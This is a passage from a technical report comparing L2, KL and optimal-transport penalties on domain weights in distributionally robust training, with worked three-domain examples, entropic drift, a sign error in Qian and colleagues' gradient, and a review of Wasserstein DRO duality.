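Several researchers have proved versions of this result for other purposes. Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, study distances between Gaussian mixtures and require the transport plan to be a Gaussian mixture too. This reduces the problem to a small optimal-transport problem between the component weights. Because the plan is restricted, the resulting distance is an upper bound on the true Wasserstein distance (*Variational Inference with Mixtures of Isotropic Gaussians*, 2025).

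*Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) gives a cruder bound on the distance between two mixtures of the same components, equal to the total variation of their weights times the largest distance between any two components. If the adversary moves 0.2 of the weight from handwriting to printed digits, this bound is 0.2 × 20 = 4, whereas the optimal-transport bound is 0.2 × 5 = 1.

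The same argument works with an f-divergence as the ground cost. Nguyen and Wei (2026), in *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models*, state that the f-divergence between two mixtures is at most the optimal-transport distance between their weights when M_ij is the f-divergence between components i and j. Total variation is an f-divergence, so M_ij can be the total variation between domains i and j. This fixes a defect of the L2 bound, which treated moving weight between two identical domains as a real change. Such a move now has an optimal-transport distance of zero.

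The bound can still be loose. Suppose a third domain is an even blend of the first two. Moving all the weight from the third domain to an even split between the first two leaves the data unchanged, but the penalty for the move is positive. A small change in the data doesn't generally imply a small optimal-transport distance between the weights. Inequalities that bound this distance by the change in the data, which Nguyen and Wei call inverse bounds, hold only under conditions on the components. For mixtures of Gaussians with unknown centres, the general inverse bound is very weak. Reducing the total variation between the data distributions from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ lowers the bound on the distance between the mixing distributions by less than a third.

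The mixture bound means that any mixture whose domain weights are within optimal-transport distance τ of the prior weights lies in the Wasserstein ball of radius τ around the prior mixture. A guarantee for the ball therefore covers all these mixtures. The ball is larger than the set of mixtures because it also allows changes to the images themselves.

### When no move pays

Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, so that changing an example by a distance d changes its loss by at most Ld. Moving from the data of domain i to the data of domain j along the best transport plan then changes the average loss by at most L times the average distance:

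f_j − f_i ≤ L M_ij.

If λ is at least L, no gap exceeds λM_ij, so the adversary leaves every weight at its prior value and training minimises q·f, as it would without an adversary. Under a hard radius τ, the same inequality limits the extra worst-case loss to Lτ.

The collapse only requires λ to reach the largest ratio (f_j − f_i)/M_ij among the K domains, which the operator can compute from measured losses. The condition λ ≥ L is stricter than this, and the Lipschitz constant L of a neural network can be very large. In the digit example, the largest ratio is 0.3/5 = 0.06, so the adversary would move no weight at λ = 1. Under an L2 penalty, the adversary moves some weight whenever the losses differ, however large λ is, provided every domain has positive prior weight.

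If λ is above the largest ratio throughout training, the "robust" run is ordinary training with fixed weights, and any improvement over another run with the same weights is noise. Reporting how often the adversary moved any weight would show whether this happened. Losses shrink during training, so a λ low enough for the adversary to move weight at the start may be too high later.

The Lipschitz argument also requires the ground cost to include labels, because the threshold protects against corrupt domains only when M separates them from the others. Suppose two domains contain the same images but one has corrupt labels, and M measures only differences between images. The cost between the domains is then zero while the loss gap is large, so no value of λ prevents all the clean domain's weight from moving to the corrupt one.

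### Adding entropy

Qian and colleagues use a version of optimal transport with an entropy term, which Cuturi introduced to speed up computation. Let ε be the weight on this term, so that

OT_ε(p, q) = min over couplings P of the sum over i and j of (P_ij M_ij + ε P_ij log P_ij).

The entropy term rewards plans that spread weight over many destinations. The adversary can again treat each domain separately. Setting the derivative with respect to P_ij to zero, with the weight leaving domain i fixed at q_i, gives

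P_ij = q_i exp((f_j − λM_ij)/(λε)) / the sum over k of exp((f_k − λM_ik)/(λε)).

Each domain i's weight is now divided among all destinations j with finite ground cost, and those with the highest f_j − λM_ij receive the largest shares. The worst-case weight p_j is the sum of the shares that j receives from all domains i. *Decentralized Convex Optimization on Time-Varying Networks with Application to Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022) gives the same split for λ = 1. As ε goes to zero, the split approaches the threshold rule. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) illustrates this for points in space, where entropy blurs the boundaries between regions that send their mass to different destinations.

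Cuturi and Peyré prove that this solution changes smoothly with the losses. In this report's notation, if the vector of losses changes by some L2 distance, the vector of weights changes by at most 1/(λε) times that distance. Equivalently, λOT_ε is strongly convex in p with constant λε, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic penalty with that constant. Qian and colleagues prove only that their version is convex, and they chose L2 for their faster convergence result because L2 is strongly convex. Entropic optimal transport is also strongly convex, although its constant shrinks with ε.

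The formula also has a KL interpretation. Suppose that, regardless of the losses, each domain spreads its weight across the domains in proportion to exp(−M_ij/ε), so that nearby domains receive more than distant ones. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) shows that the adversary's problem is equivalent to starting from this spread and incurring a KL penalty for leaving it. For domain weights, the KL multiplier is λε, and the penalty applies separately to the weight from each original domain. The entropic method is therefore partly a KL method, centred on a smoothed version of the prior.

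### Drift away from the prior

This blurring has an awkward consequence. If every domain has the same loss, a robust method has no reason to change the weights. Under the entropic penalty, they become

p_j = the sum over i of q_i exp(−M_ij/ε) / the sum over k of exp(−M_ik/ε),

which generally differs from q. The losses have dropped out of this formula, and so has λ. Raising the multiplier therefore doesn't bring the weights back to the prior, as it does for L2, KL and plain optimal transport. It holds them ever more tightly to the blurred prior.

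The table shows the drift for two domains with prior weights 0.9 and 0.1 and equal losses.

| ε divided by the ground cost between the domains | Weight on the first domain |
|---|---|
| 0 (no entropy) | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 0.805 |
| 1 | 0.685 |

At ε equal to the ground cost, more than a fifth of the total weight has moved even though the domains have equal losses. This would override the priorities of an operator who set the prior from contracts or traffic. With two domains, a uniform prior and a symmetric cost, the drift cancels exactly. Qian and colleagues used a uniform prior on their two pet collections, so their test could not detect the drift.

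The problem also affects a hard radius. Wang and colleagues show that the smallest feasible entropic ball contains only the blurred prior. With their definition and a finite set of domains, that ball has a negative radius. A radius of zero therefore already allows some movement, and a small enough ball excludes q.

*Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters* (Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort, 2020) traces the bias to the distribution that the entropy term compares the transport plan with. The formula above implicitly uses a uniform distribution. An identity in the paper shows that this adds a penalty of ε times the KL divergence between p and uniform weights, which pulls the weights towards equality. Comparing the plan with the product of p and q removes that pull but tends to concentrate the weights. As ε becomes large, the best plan approaches this product, whose transport cost is lowest when p puts all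 its weight on the domain with the smallest average cost from the prior.

Janati and colleagues calculate both effects when averaging Gaussians that have a common variance σ². With squared distance as the cost, the uniform version gives an average with variance σ² + ε/2, and the product version gives σ² − ε/2, or a single point if ε is too large. They recommend the Sinkhorn divergence,

OT_ε(p, q) − ½ OT_ε(p, p) − ½ OT_ε(q, q),

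which gives exactly σ² in this case. It would also fix the drift in domain weights under suitable conditions. For a symmetric M, the gradients of the first two terms cancel at p = q. If the divergence is also convex in p, then q is a minimum, and equal losses leave the weights at the prior. Convexity holds when the cost is a Euclidean distance or its square, but a matrix of Wasserstein distances between domains need not meet the required condition. The correction also removes the explicit formula for the worst-case weights. For a small number of domains, a simpler remedy is to keep ε well below the smallest ground cost between different domains, or to leave entropy out.

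### The gradient and its sign

Qian and colleagues update the weights by gradient steps, which requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to p. It comes from the dual problem. Give each domain two prices, u_j for weight arriving at j and v_i for weight leaving i. Then

OT_ε(p, q) = max over u and v of [u·p + v·q − ε times the sum over i and j of exp((u_j + v_i − M_ij)/ε − 1)].

The weights p appear only in the term u·p, so the gradient with respect to p is u*, the best choice of u. Cuturi and Peyré give the same result. Adding a constant to every entry of u* has no effect, because the weights must sum to one.

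Qian and colleagues' appendix uses a multiplier α with the opposite sign. Their dual contains −α·p, whose derivative with respect to p is −α*, but they give the gradient as +α*. A small example confirms the error. Suppose two domains have prior weights of one half each, current weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a ground cost of 1 between them. Without entropy, the distance is 0.2. Moving 0.01 of weight from the second domain to the first raises it to 0.21, so the correct gradient is larger for the first domain by 1. Their α* is smaller for the first domain by 1, which matches a gradient of −α*.

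With the printed sign, the penalty would push the adversary away from the prior, more strongly as λ grows. In the published plots, however, a suitable λ limits how far the weights move, so the experiments probably used the correct sign. A reimplementation based on the appendix needs the opposite sign from the one printed. With few domains, the gradient is unnecessary because the explicit split gives the worst-case weights for the current losses without Sinkhorn iteration.

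### Zero prior weights

Unlike KL, optimal transport and L2 can both give weight to a domain whose prior weight is zero, but they differ in which domains lose weight as a result. Under L2, when the new domain's loss rises, the weight it gains comes equally from all the other domains, as long as all the weights stay positive. Under plain optimal transport, the weight comes only from domains whose losses are low enough and whose distances to the new domain are short enough to pass the threshold. If a cloud provider adds a customer who sends printed forms, that customer would take weight from existing printed-digit customers before more distant customers with similar losses. This use of distance is a better reason to choose optimal transport than KL's inability to give weight to domains with zero prior weight, though it depends on having meaningful distances.

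A uniform prior, such as the one in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, has no zero weights. That method's update multiplies each weight by an exponential of the group's loss. Under such an update, a weight that started at zero would stay there, whatever the penalty. An operator whose prior contains a true zero therefore needs an additive update or an explicit solution, as well as a suitable distance.

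### Clients that nobody has seen

In all these formulas, weight can move only among the K known domains. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) removes this restriction. Its example is a developer who can test an app on users in Hong Kong but wants to release it in New York. Each user, or client, has their own data distribution, drawn at random from the city's meta-distribution, a distribution over data distributions. The aim is to certify a fixed model, not to train one, by bounding its loss in New York using only measurements from Hong Kong.

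The two cities' meta-distributions may differ by at most a known radius τ. If the distance between them is an f-divergence, the new city has the same types of client in different proportions. If it is a Wasserstein distance, the new city can also have new types of client. The ground cost between two clients is then the Wasserstein distance between their data, as in the mixture bound, but it is defined for every possible client rather than only K known ones.

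Without any shift, the average loss of unseen clients is at most the measured average plus an error that shrinks as the number of clients K and the number of examples per client grow. Najafi and colleagues also bound the share of clients whose loss exceeds a threshold t, for all thresholds at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for losses between 0 and 1, this share is at most the fraction of tested clients whose measured loss is at least

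t − √(log((K + 1)/δ)/(2n_k)),

plus √(log(2(K + 1)/δ)/(2K)), where n_k is the number of examples held by client k. With 500 clients, 1,000 examples each and 95% confidence, the threshold moves by about 0.07 and the share rises by about 10 percentage points. A bound of this kind is informative about the typical client but says little about the worst 5%.

For f-divergence shifts, the server reweights the tested clients to maximize the average loss, subject to the divergence limit and a small allowance for sampling error. This is the usual reweighting adversary with a uniform prior. Each client reports its ordinary loss once, and the method can bound both the average loss and the share of clients whose loss exceeds any given threshold.

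Wasserstein shifts require more from the clients. Client k reports its worst-case loss when its own data distribution may move by up to a distance ρ_k. The server chooses the radii ρ_k to maximise the average of these losses, keeping the average radius at roughly τ, so it needs to query each client repeatedly at different radii. The theorem covers only the average loss.

For that average, the guarantee is equivalent to an ordinary Wasserstein guarantee around the clients' pooled data, with equal weight on each client. By the mixture bound, moving the clients by an average distance of τ moves the pool by at most τ. Conversely, any plan for moving the pool also determines where each client's data go, and the clients then move by an average distance no greater than the plan's. The federated method contributes a way to compute this guarantee, up to sampling error, without collecting the data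 in one place.

Najafi and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated networks of 1,000 clients with 1,000 examples each, built from the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN, EMNIST and ImageNet. They made clients differ by applying a random linear distortion to each client's images, varying the mix of labels, or both. Bounds computed from 500 clients held for the wider population. For f-divergence shifts, they built source and target networks from CIFAR-10 images with different mixes of resolutions or colours, and both the chi-square and KL bounds held on the target. For Wasserstein shifts, they used the linear distortions. The bounds held again, including for the share of clients above a threshold, which the theorem does not cover.

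These experiments test each certificate on the kind of shift it was designed for. The f-divergence certificate is tested on new proportions of existing image types, and the Wasserstein certificate on slightly distorted images. The experiments don't show how an operator would determine τ for a city where nobody has collected data, and the guarantee fails if τ is too small.

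## The two weight penalties on the same examples

Suppose three domains, A, B and C, have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and equal prior weights. A and B might be hospitals with the same make of scanner, and C a hospital with a different make. The ground cost is 0.1 between A and B, and 1 between C and either of the others. The penalties are again (λ/2)‖p − q‖² and λ OT(p, q), without the entropy term, and we start with λ = 1.

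Under L2, each weight changes by the domain's loss minus the average loss of 0.5. A's weight falls by 0.3, C's rises by 0.3, and B's stays the same, so the weights are (0.033, 0.333, 0.633). Under optimal transport, all of A's weight moves to B, because the loss gap of 0.3 exceeds the transport penalty of 0.1. Moving it to C instead would raise the loss by 0.6 but incur a penalty of 1. C therefore keeps its third, and the weights are (0, 0.667, 0.333).

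| Weights on A, B and C | Expected loss | Squared L2 distance from the prior | OT distance from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 adversary: (0.033, 0.333, 0.633) | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| OT adversary: (0, 0.667, 0.333) | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.033 |

Moving A's weight to B is the larger of the two shifts by the L2 measure, but it is a ninth as large as the other by the transport measure.

λ = 1 is not comparable across the two penalties, because doubling every ground cost affects the OT adversary the same way as doubling λ. But no choice of λ would make the L2 adversary pick (0, 0.667, 0.333). With a uniform prior, the L2 penalty treats all domains alike. If C had a higher loss than B but less weight, the adversary could swap their weights and raise the expected loss at no extra penalty. The weights therefore always rank in the same order as the losses under L2, as they do under chi-square and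 KL, but optimal transport can break this order.

It does so here because the costs are unequal. If every move cost 1 and λ were 0.5, A's weight would go directly to C. Gotoh and colleagues prove that, for a small total-variation radius, the adversary likewise moves weight from the outcome with the lowest loss to the one with the highest.

In the next training step, the L2 adversary makes the model learn mostly from C, while the OT adversary makes it learn mostly from B and not at all from A. Ignoring A may do little harm if what the model learns on B carries over to A, which is plausible for two hospitals with the same scanner. Once the loss on B falls to within 0.1 of the loss on A, A keeps its weight again. At λ = 1, the OT adversary shifts weight between A and B only when their losses differ by more than 0.1, and between C and the others only when the difference exceeds 1.

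There is some evidence that similarity between domains should influence which ones a model trains on. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) compares two methods on three groups whose correct linear classifiers differ by successive rotations of 30 degrees. The left and centre groups had 499 examples each, and the right group had two. Group DRO split its weight between the left and right groups. The paper's method gives more weight to the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups, and it trained mostly on the centre group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.59, against 0.77 for Group DRO.

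An OT penalty would not reproduce that result. A classifier that suits the centre has its lowest loss there, so the OT adversary could only move weight away from the centre. The experiment supports using similarity to predict how learning transfers between groups, which is different from using it to set the penalty on the adversary's moves.

### Changing the multiplier

The table follows both adversaries as λ falls, with the losses held fixed.

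| λ | L2 weights on A, B, C | OT weights on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.303, 0.333, 0.363 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 3.1 | 0.237, 0.333, 0.430 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 2.9 | 0.230, 0.333, 0.437 | 0, 0.667, 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.033, 0.333, 0.633 | 0, 0.667, 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.200, 0.800 | 0, 0.667, 0.333 |
| 0.32 | 0, 0.031, 0.969 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

As λ falls, the L2 weights change continuously, with A's weight reaching zero at λ = 0.9 and B's at λ = 0.3. The OT weights jump three times. At λ = 3, A's weight moves to B, because the penalty for that move has fallen to the loss gap of 0.3. At λ = 1/3, A's weight goes to C instead, because the extra 0.3 of loss now covers the extra 0.9λ of penalty. At λ = 0.3, B's own weight also moves to C. Both adversaries reach the one-hot solution at λ = 0.3 only because the cost between B and C is 1.

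An operator tuning λ would therefore see no difference between 0.5, 1 and 2 under optimal transport, but near λ = 3 small errors in the measured losses can shift a lot of weight. At λ = 2.9, if the measured loss on B drops by 0.02, a third of the total weight returns to A. Under L2, the same error changes no weight by more than 0.005.

The shapes of the two ambiguity sets explain the difference. Both sets are two-dimensional because the three weights sum to one. As long as no weight reaches zero, the weights within a given L2 distance of the prior form a disc. The weights within a given OT distance form a long, thin hexagon, because the budget that moves 0.01 of the weight to C moves 0.1 between A and B. As the losses change, the point of highest expected loss moves smoothly around the edge of the disc, but on the hexagon it stays at one corner and then jumps to another.

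*Temporal Robustness in Discrete Time Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) proves that a Wasserstein ball has flat sides of this kind for any finite set of outcomes. *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2025) makes a related distinction between the weighted L2 distance, which is differentiable, and total variation, which is not.

### Only two domains

With two domains and a symmetric cost, the matrix M contains a single number m. If the adversary shifts s of the weight to the domain with the higher loss, the L2 penalty is λs² and the OT penalty is λms. If the prior is uniform and the losses differ by g, the L2 adversary shifts g/(2λ), up to one half. The OT adversary shifts nothing when g is below λm and the full half when g is above it.

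The only difference is that one penalty is quadratic and the other linear, and even this disappears under a hard radius. An L2 radius r allows shifts of up to r/√2 and an OT radius τ allows shifts of up to τ/m, so setting τ = mr/√2 gives the same ambiguity set and the same trained model. The entropy term adds no geometry either.

### A domain split into copies

Suppose the operator records hospital C under m names and splits its data and prior weight equally among them. The L2 penalty for moving weight into C is then m times smaller, as with the two halves earlier, while the OT penalty stays the same if the transport cost between the names is zero. In the example with λ = 1, the combined weight on C changes as follows.

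| Copies of C | Total weight on C, L2 | Total weight on C, OT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 0.333 |
| Very many | 0.967 | 0.333 |

The hospital's weight under the L2 penalty rises by half, even though nothing about the hospital has changed. A small positive transport cost between copies would stop the OT adversary from moving weight between them because of random differences in their measured losses.

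Optimal transport gives no protection against duplicate domains if the operator also resets the prior to uniform over the new list of names. If C appears twice in that list, it starts with half the weight instead of a third. The OT adversary does not change this weight, while the L2 adversary raises it to 0.867. Since a uniform prior is the usual default, an operator should check for duplicate domains under either penalty.

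### A domain with a runaway loss

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a domain with corrupt labels or an unfamiliar format can have a very high loss. If C's loss rises to 8 while the others stay the same, both adversaries now put all the weight on C at λ = 1.

When C's loss is 1.2, its weight is 0.85 under the L2 penalty but still one third under optimal transport. Under optimal transport, A's weight moves to C once C's loss passes 1.4, and B's weight moves there once the loss passes 1.5. Distance therefore delays the shift of all the weight to C, but no fixed multiplier prevents it if C's loss can keep rising.

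A radius does limit how much weight C can gain, however high its loss. With an L2 radius of 0.1, C gains at most 0.1 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.082, and the worst-case weights when its loss is 8 are (0.290, 0.295, 0.415). With an OT radius of 0.1, C gains at most 0.1, because each unit of weight moved to C travels a distance of 1, and the worst-case weights are (0.233, 0.333, 0.433).

The two radii have different units, so the similarity of these results means little. More importantly, the OT limit depends on distance, whereas the L2 limit is the same for every domain. An OT radius therefore protects well against a corrupt domain that is far from the others, but poorly against one that is close to another domain. If C were ten times farther away, the same OT radius would let its weight rise by only 0.01. But if the corrupt domain were B, with a loss of 8, and C's loss were back at 0.8, all of A's weight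 could move to B for a transport cost of 0.033. The rest of the budget would move 0.067 from C to B, raising B's weight to 0.733. Under the L2 radius, B's weight could not exceed 0.415.

Piratla and colleagues show that a noisy group can dominate in training as well as in theory. When they flipped a fifth of the training labels in one of three groups, Group DRO trained on that group alone. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their method. All three groups had the same distribution of inputs, so an OT penalty could have limited the noisy group's influence only if its ground cost included labels.

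### A domain with no prior weight

Now suppose one of the three customers has not started using the service, and the operator gives it a prior weight of zero. The losses and ground costs are the original ones, and λ = 1.

| Prior weights on A, B, C | L2 | OT | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.426, 0.574, 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.354, 0, 0.646 |

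In the first row, the new customer is C. The L2 adversary gives it 0.3 of the weight, while the OT adversary leaves it at zero because it is too far away. Replacing KL with optimal transport would therefore not help this customer unless λ were below 1/3. In the second row, the new customer is B, and the OT adversary moves all of A's weight to it. The L2 adversary gives B no weight because B's loss equals the average, but any increase in that loss would give it some.

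Total variation is the equal-cost case of optimal transport, but it does not always allow such moves. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn and colleagues, notes that most work on total variation restricts the adversary to outcomes that already have positive probability. Under that restriction, a customer with zero prior weight cannot gain any.

### Qian and colleagues' experiments

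Qian and colleagues put both penalties into one framework but measured accuracy only for L2. Their first task used 24 cat and dog breeds that appear in both ImageNet and the VGG pet collection. ImageNet had about 1,200 training images per class and VGG only 100, so they added flipped and rotated copies of the VGG images until the two sets were similar in size. They then fine-tuned ResNet18, an 18-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet. For the second task, they trained AlexNet on handwritten digits from MNIST and house numbers from SVHN. Each mini-batch had 100 images from each domain.

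The table compares three kinds of training. The first column of results is for separate networks, each trained on one domain. The other two columns are each for a single network trained on both domains, with either fixed equal weights or weights learned under the L2 penalty.

| Test accuracy (%) | Own domain only | Fixed equal weights | Learned weights, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets: ImageNet | 89.92 | 88.50 | 89.42 |
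| Pets: VGG | 86.85 | 89.85 | 89.35 |
| Digits: MNIST | 98.81 | 98.74 | 98.13 |
| Digits: SVHN | 91.84 | 91.33 | 92.14 |

Learned weights raised accuracy on the worst domain from 88.50% to 89.35% for pets and from 91.33% to 92.14% for digits. The easier domain lost 0.5 points on pets and 0.6 on digits, so the average over the two domains rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The method mostly shifted accuracy from the easier domain to the worst one, as the L2 objective should.

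The effect is clearer in the training losses, which were closer together with learned weights. For pets, the loss on ImageNet fell from 0.17 with equal weights to 0.12 with learned weights, and the loss on VGG rose from 0.05 to 0.11. For digits, the loss on handwriting rose from 0.001 to 0.03, and the loss on house numbers fell from 0.14 to 0.11.

The gains are small, and Qian and colleagues give no error bars, so variation between training runs could account for part of them. The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because neither task has a result for the same algorithm without it. The nearest comparison is a robust method that Chen, Lucier, Singer and Syrgkanis proposed in 2017, which scored 88.92% on the worst pet domain, but that method also trains the network differently.

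In a further test, Qian and colleagues made four domains from the ImageNet pets by adding random pixel noise with standard deviations of 0, 4, 8 and 12, or 0, 10, 20 and 30 in a harder version. Learned weights reduced the worst training loss and left the best one almost unchanged. They compared only L2 and equal weights. Optimal transport would have been a natural addition, because the noise levels lie along a line and the difference between two levels is an obvious ground cost.

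The results for the OT penalty's effect on training are plots from the two pet domains, showing the difference between the two losses and the difference between the two weights for several values of λ. Under both penalties, a smaller λ brought the losses closer together, and a larger λ held the weights closer to uniform. The pretrained network did better on ImageNet at first, but the VGG loss soon fell below the ImageNet loss, and the adversary shifted its weight toward ImageNet.

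The plots cover only two domains, so they cannot show what the geometry in the optimal-transport penalty adds. They also cannot show which penalty is stronger at a given λ, because the paper gives neither the cost matrix nor the weight of the entropy term. Because the prior is uniform, the plots don't cover the case where a domain has zero prior weight.

### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare L2 and optimal-transport penalties on the weights of the same three or more domains. Later methods typically use one penalty and compare it with plain Group DRO or equal weighting. *Scaff-PD* (2023), a federated method, allows a chi-square penalty on client weights, which is a rescaled L2 penalty because the reference weights are uniform. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses KL divergence to limit how far the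 weights on groups of speech data move from uniform.

Jian and Yang apply a Wasserstein distance to group weights, but they set the ground cost between every two different groups to 1 because "the groups have no natural geometry". The distance then reduces to total variation. This choice seems unnecessary in their main benchmark, where they formed six groups by clustering numerical representations of the prompts and responses. The distances between the cluster centres could have served as ground costs.

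In experiments that used only the group-level part of the method and changed the mix of groups at test time, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.76% on one small language model and fell from 83.44% to 83.39% on another. The baselines do not include an L2 penalty on group weights.

The finance paper *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses mixture and box sets that only reweight a fixed list of scenarios, and a Wasserstein set that also allows new scenarios. Any difference in the results could come from the distance or from the new scenarios, so the paper is less relevant here than its title suggests.

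The closest, though not exact, comparison of L2 and transport applies the penalties to individual data points. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares chi-square with a "geometric Wasserstein" distance. Under both penalties, the adversary can only reweight the training examples. The prior is uniform, so chi-square again amounts to L2.

Liu and colleagues connect each example to its k nearest neighbours and let weight move only between connected examples. Weight moves from an example with a lower loss to a neighbour with a higher one, at a rate proportional to the loss gap and to the weight remaining on the lower-loss example. If A and B were connected in the three-domain example and C were not, A's weight would move gradually to B. C would never gain weight, however high its loss, so this restriction is stricter than a finite ground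 cost.

In a regression test, a misleading feature rose with the target in 95% of the 10,000 training examples and fell as the target rose in the other 5%. The test data had stronger versions of the minority pattern, and the root-mean-square error on them was 0.71–0.76 for chi-square and 0.48–0.51 for the geometric method. Chi-square did better on the majority examples in the training data, with an error of 0.41 against 0.49. After Liu and colleagues corrupted the targets of 20 examples, the test errors rose to 0.84–0.86 for chi-square but only to 0.53–0.56 for the geometric method. Chi-square allows weight to concentrate on isolated noisy points, while the geometric method's neighbour graph makes this difficult.

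They also varied the graph while keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. With k = 5 or 20, the test errors stayed near 0.5. With k = 100, the graph no longer separated the majority from the minority, and the errors rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. This is the best available evidence that the geometry itself produces the gain.

The advantage also appeared on real data:

| Accuracy (%) | Average-loss training | Chi-square | Geometric Wasserstein |
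|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, test set | 11.6 | 42.0 | 69.6 |
| Radar signals, easier class | 95.2 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Radar signals, harder class | 48.1 | 51.9 | 74.1 |

In the digit task, 15% of the training images had the same relation between colour and label as the test set. An adversary that reweights individual images can give these more weight.

Liu and colleagues limit the shift by the number of flow steps instead of a fixed radius, and they add a small entropy term. The two adversaries may therefore differ in strength as well as in geometry. The results may also not carry over to domain weights, because a graph of thousands of examples can separate dense minorities from isolated errors, while a matrix for three or four domains contains only a few distances. *Geometry-Calibrated DRO* (Liu et al., 2024), a follow-up for regression, again uses the geometry of the data to reduce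 the influence of noisy examples, and reports better results than conventional robust methods.

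## Optimal transport applied to the data points

In Wasserstein DRO, the adversary moves individual examples instead of reweighting domains. Each of the n training examples starts with weight 1/n, and c(z, z') is the ground cost of turning example z into example z'.

### The worst case for each example

Let ℓ(z) be the loss of a fixed model on example z, and let P_n be the training distribution. Under a multiplier λ, the adversary chooses a distribution Q that maximises

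(average of ℓ under Q) − λ OT(Q, P_n).

By the same argument as for the threshold rule, the adversary can find the best destination for each example separately, so the maximum is

(1/n) × the sum over i of max over z' of [ℓ(z') − λ c(z_i, z')].

The formula for domain weights is the same theorem applied to a space of K points. The variable z' ranges over the K domains, the prior weight q_i replaces 1/n, the domain loss f_j replaces ℓ(z'), and M_ij replaces c(z_i, z').

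With a hard radius τ, the worst-case loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of {λτ + (1/n) × the sum over i of max over z' of [ℓ(z') − λ c(z_i, z')]}.

Every λ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because any Q within the radius has a transport cost of at most τ, so its loss exceeds its penalised value by at most λτ. It is harder to show that the best λ makes the bound exact. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) prove this with elementary tools in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the adversary mixes two distributions, the losses mix in the same proportions and the transport cost is at most the mixture of the two costs. The worst-case loss is therefore a concave function of τ, so its tangent lines determine it, and each λ is the slope of one of them.

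The equality can fail at a radius of zero. Suppose every training point is at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is then 0 at radius zero but 1 at any positive radius.

Three papers established the duality in its modern form. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, turned the worst case over a ball around a sample into a finite convex programme for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Earlier methods relied on global optimisation, with no guarantee of finding the worst case.

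Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, extended the duality to any starting distribution on any Polish space, a broad class that includes both finite sets and spaces of images. A few days later, Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, published a similar theorem with a proof that constructs the worst case. They found that, with n training examples, if a worst-case distribution exists, one of them has at most n + 1 points. Each training example moves whole to a single destination, except one that may split between two. A hard radius produced the same kind of partial move between domains.

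The duality makes a hard problem manageable. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that even checking whether a given distribution lies in the ball is computationally intractable in general. The dual requires only a search over one number, λ, and one maximisation per example, although that maximisation can be hard. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the theorem to several ground costs with a separate budget for each, so an operator could limit changes in brightness and shape separately.

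### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a model predicts a target y from a single number x as wx, and its loss is the squared error (wx − y)². The adversary may change x at a cost of (x' − x)² but may not change y. Let r = wx − y be the original error. If the adversary shifts x by d, the penalised loss is

(r + wd)² − λd².

When λ > w², the best shift is d = wr/(λ − w²), and the penalised loss becomes r²λ/(λ − w²). The table shows the result for w = 2 and a training example with x = 1 and y = 1, so the original loss is 1.

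| λ | x moves from 1 to | Loss after the move | Loss minus transport penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 | 5 |
| 4.4 | 6 | 121 | 11 |
| 4 or less | No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

When λ is below w² = 4, the loss grows faster than the penalty as x moves away, so the adversary can raise the penalised loss without limit. When λ is exactly 4, the two squared terms cancel, but the remaining term still grows with d unless r is zero. With domain weights, the adversary cannot raise the penalised loss without limit because it can only move weight among K domains.

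A fixed multiplier therefore imposes a hard cap on the model. If λ = 4, training can never choose a slope of 2 or more in absolute value unless it fits every example perfectly. A radius has no such cap. If S is the mean squared error over the training data and τ limits the average squared shift, minimising the dual over λ gives a worst-case loss of

(√S + |w|√τ)²,

which is finite for every w. The matching multiplier is w² + |w|√(S/τ), so it always stays above the threshold, but it depends on the model.

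The ground cost must also grow at least as fast as the loss at long distances. Gao and Kleywegt show that if the loss grows faster, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. This would happen here if the cost were |x' − x| instead of its square. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, distances are bounded and a continuous loss has a finite maximum at any λ.

### Norm penalties in linear models

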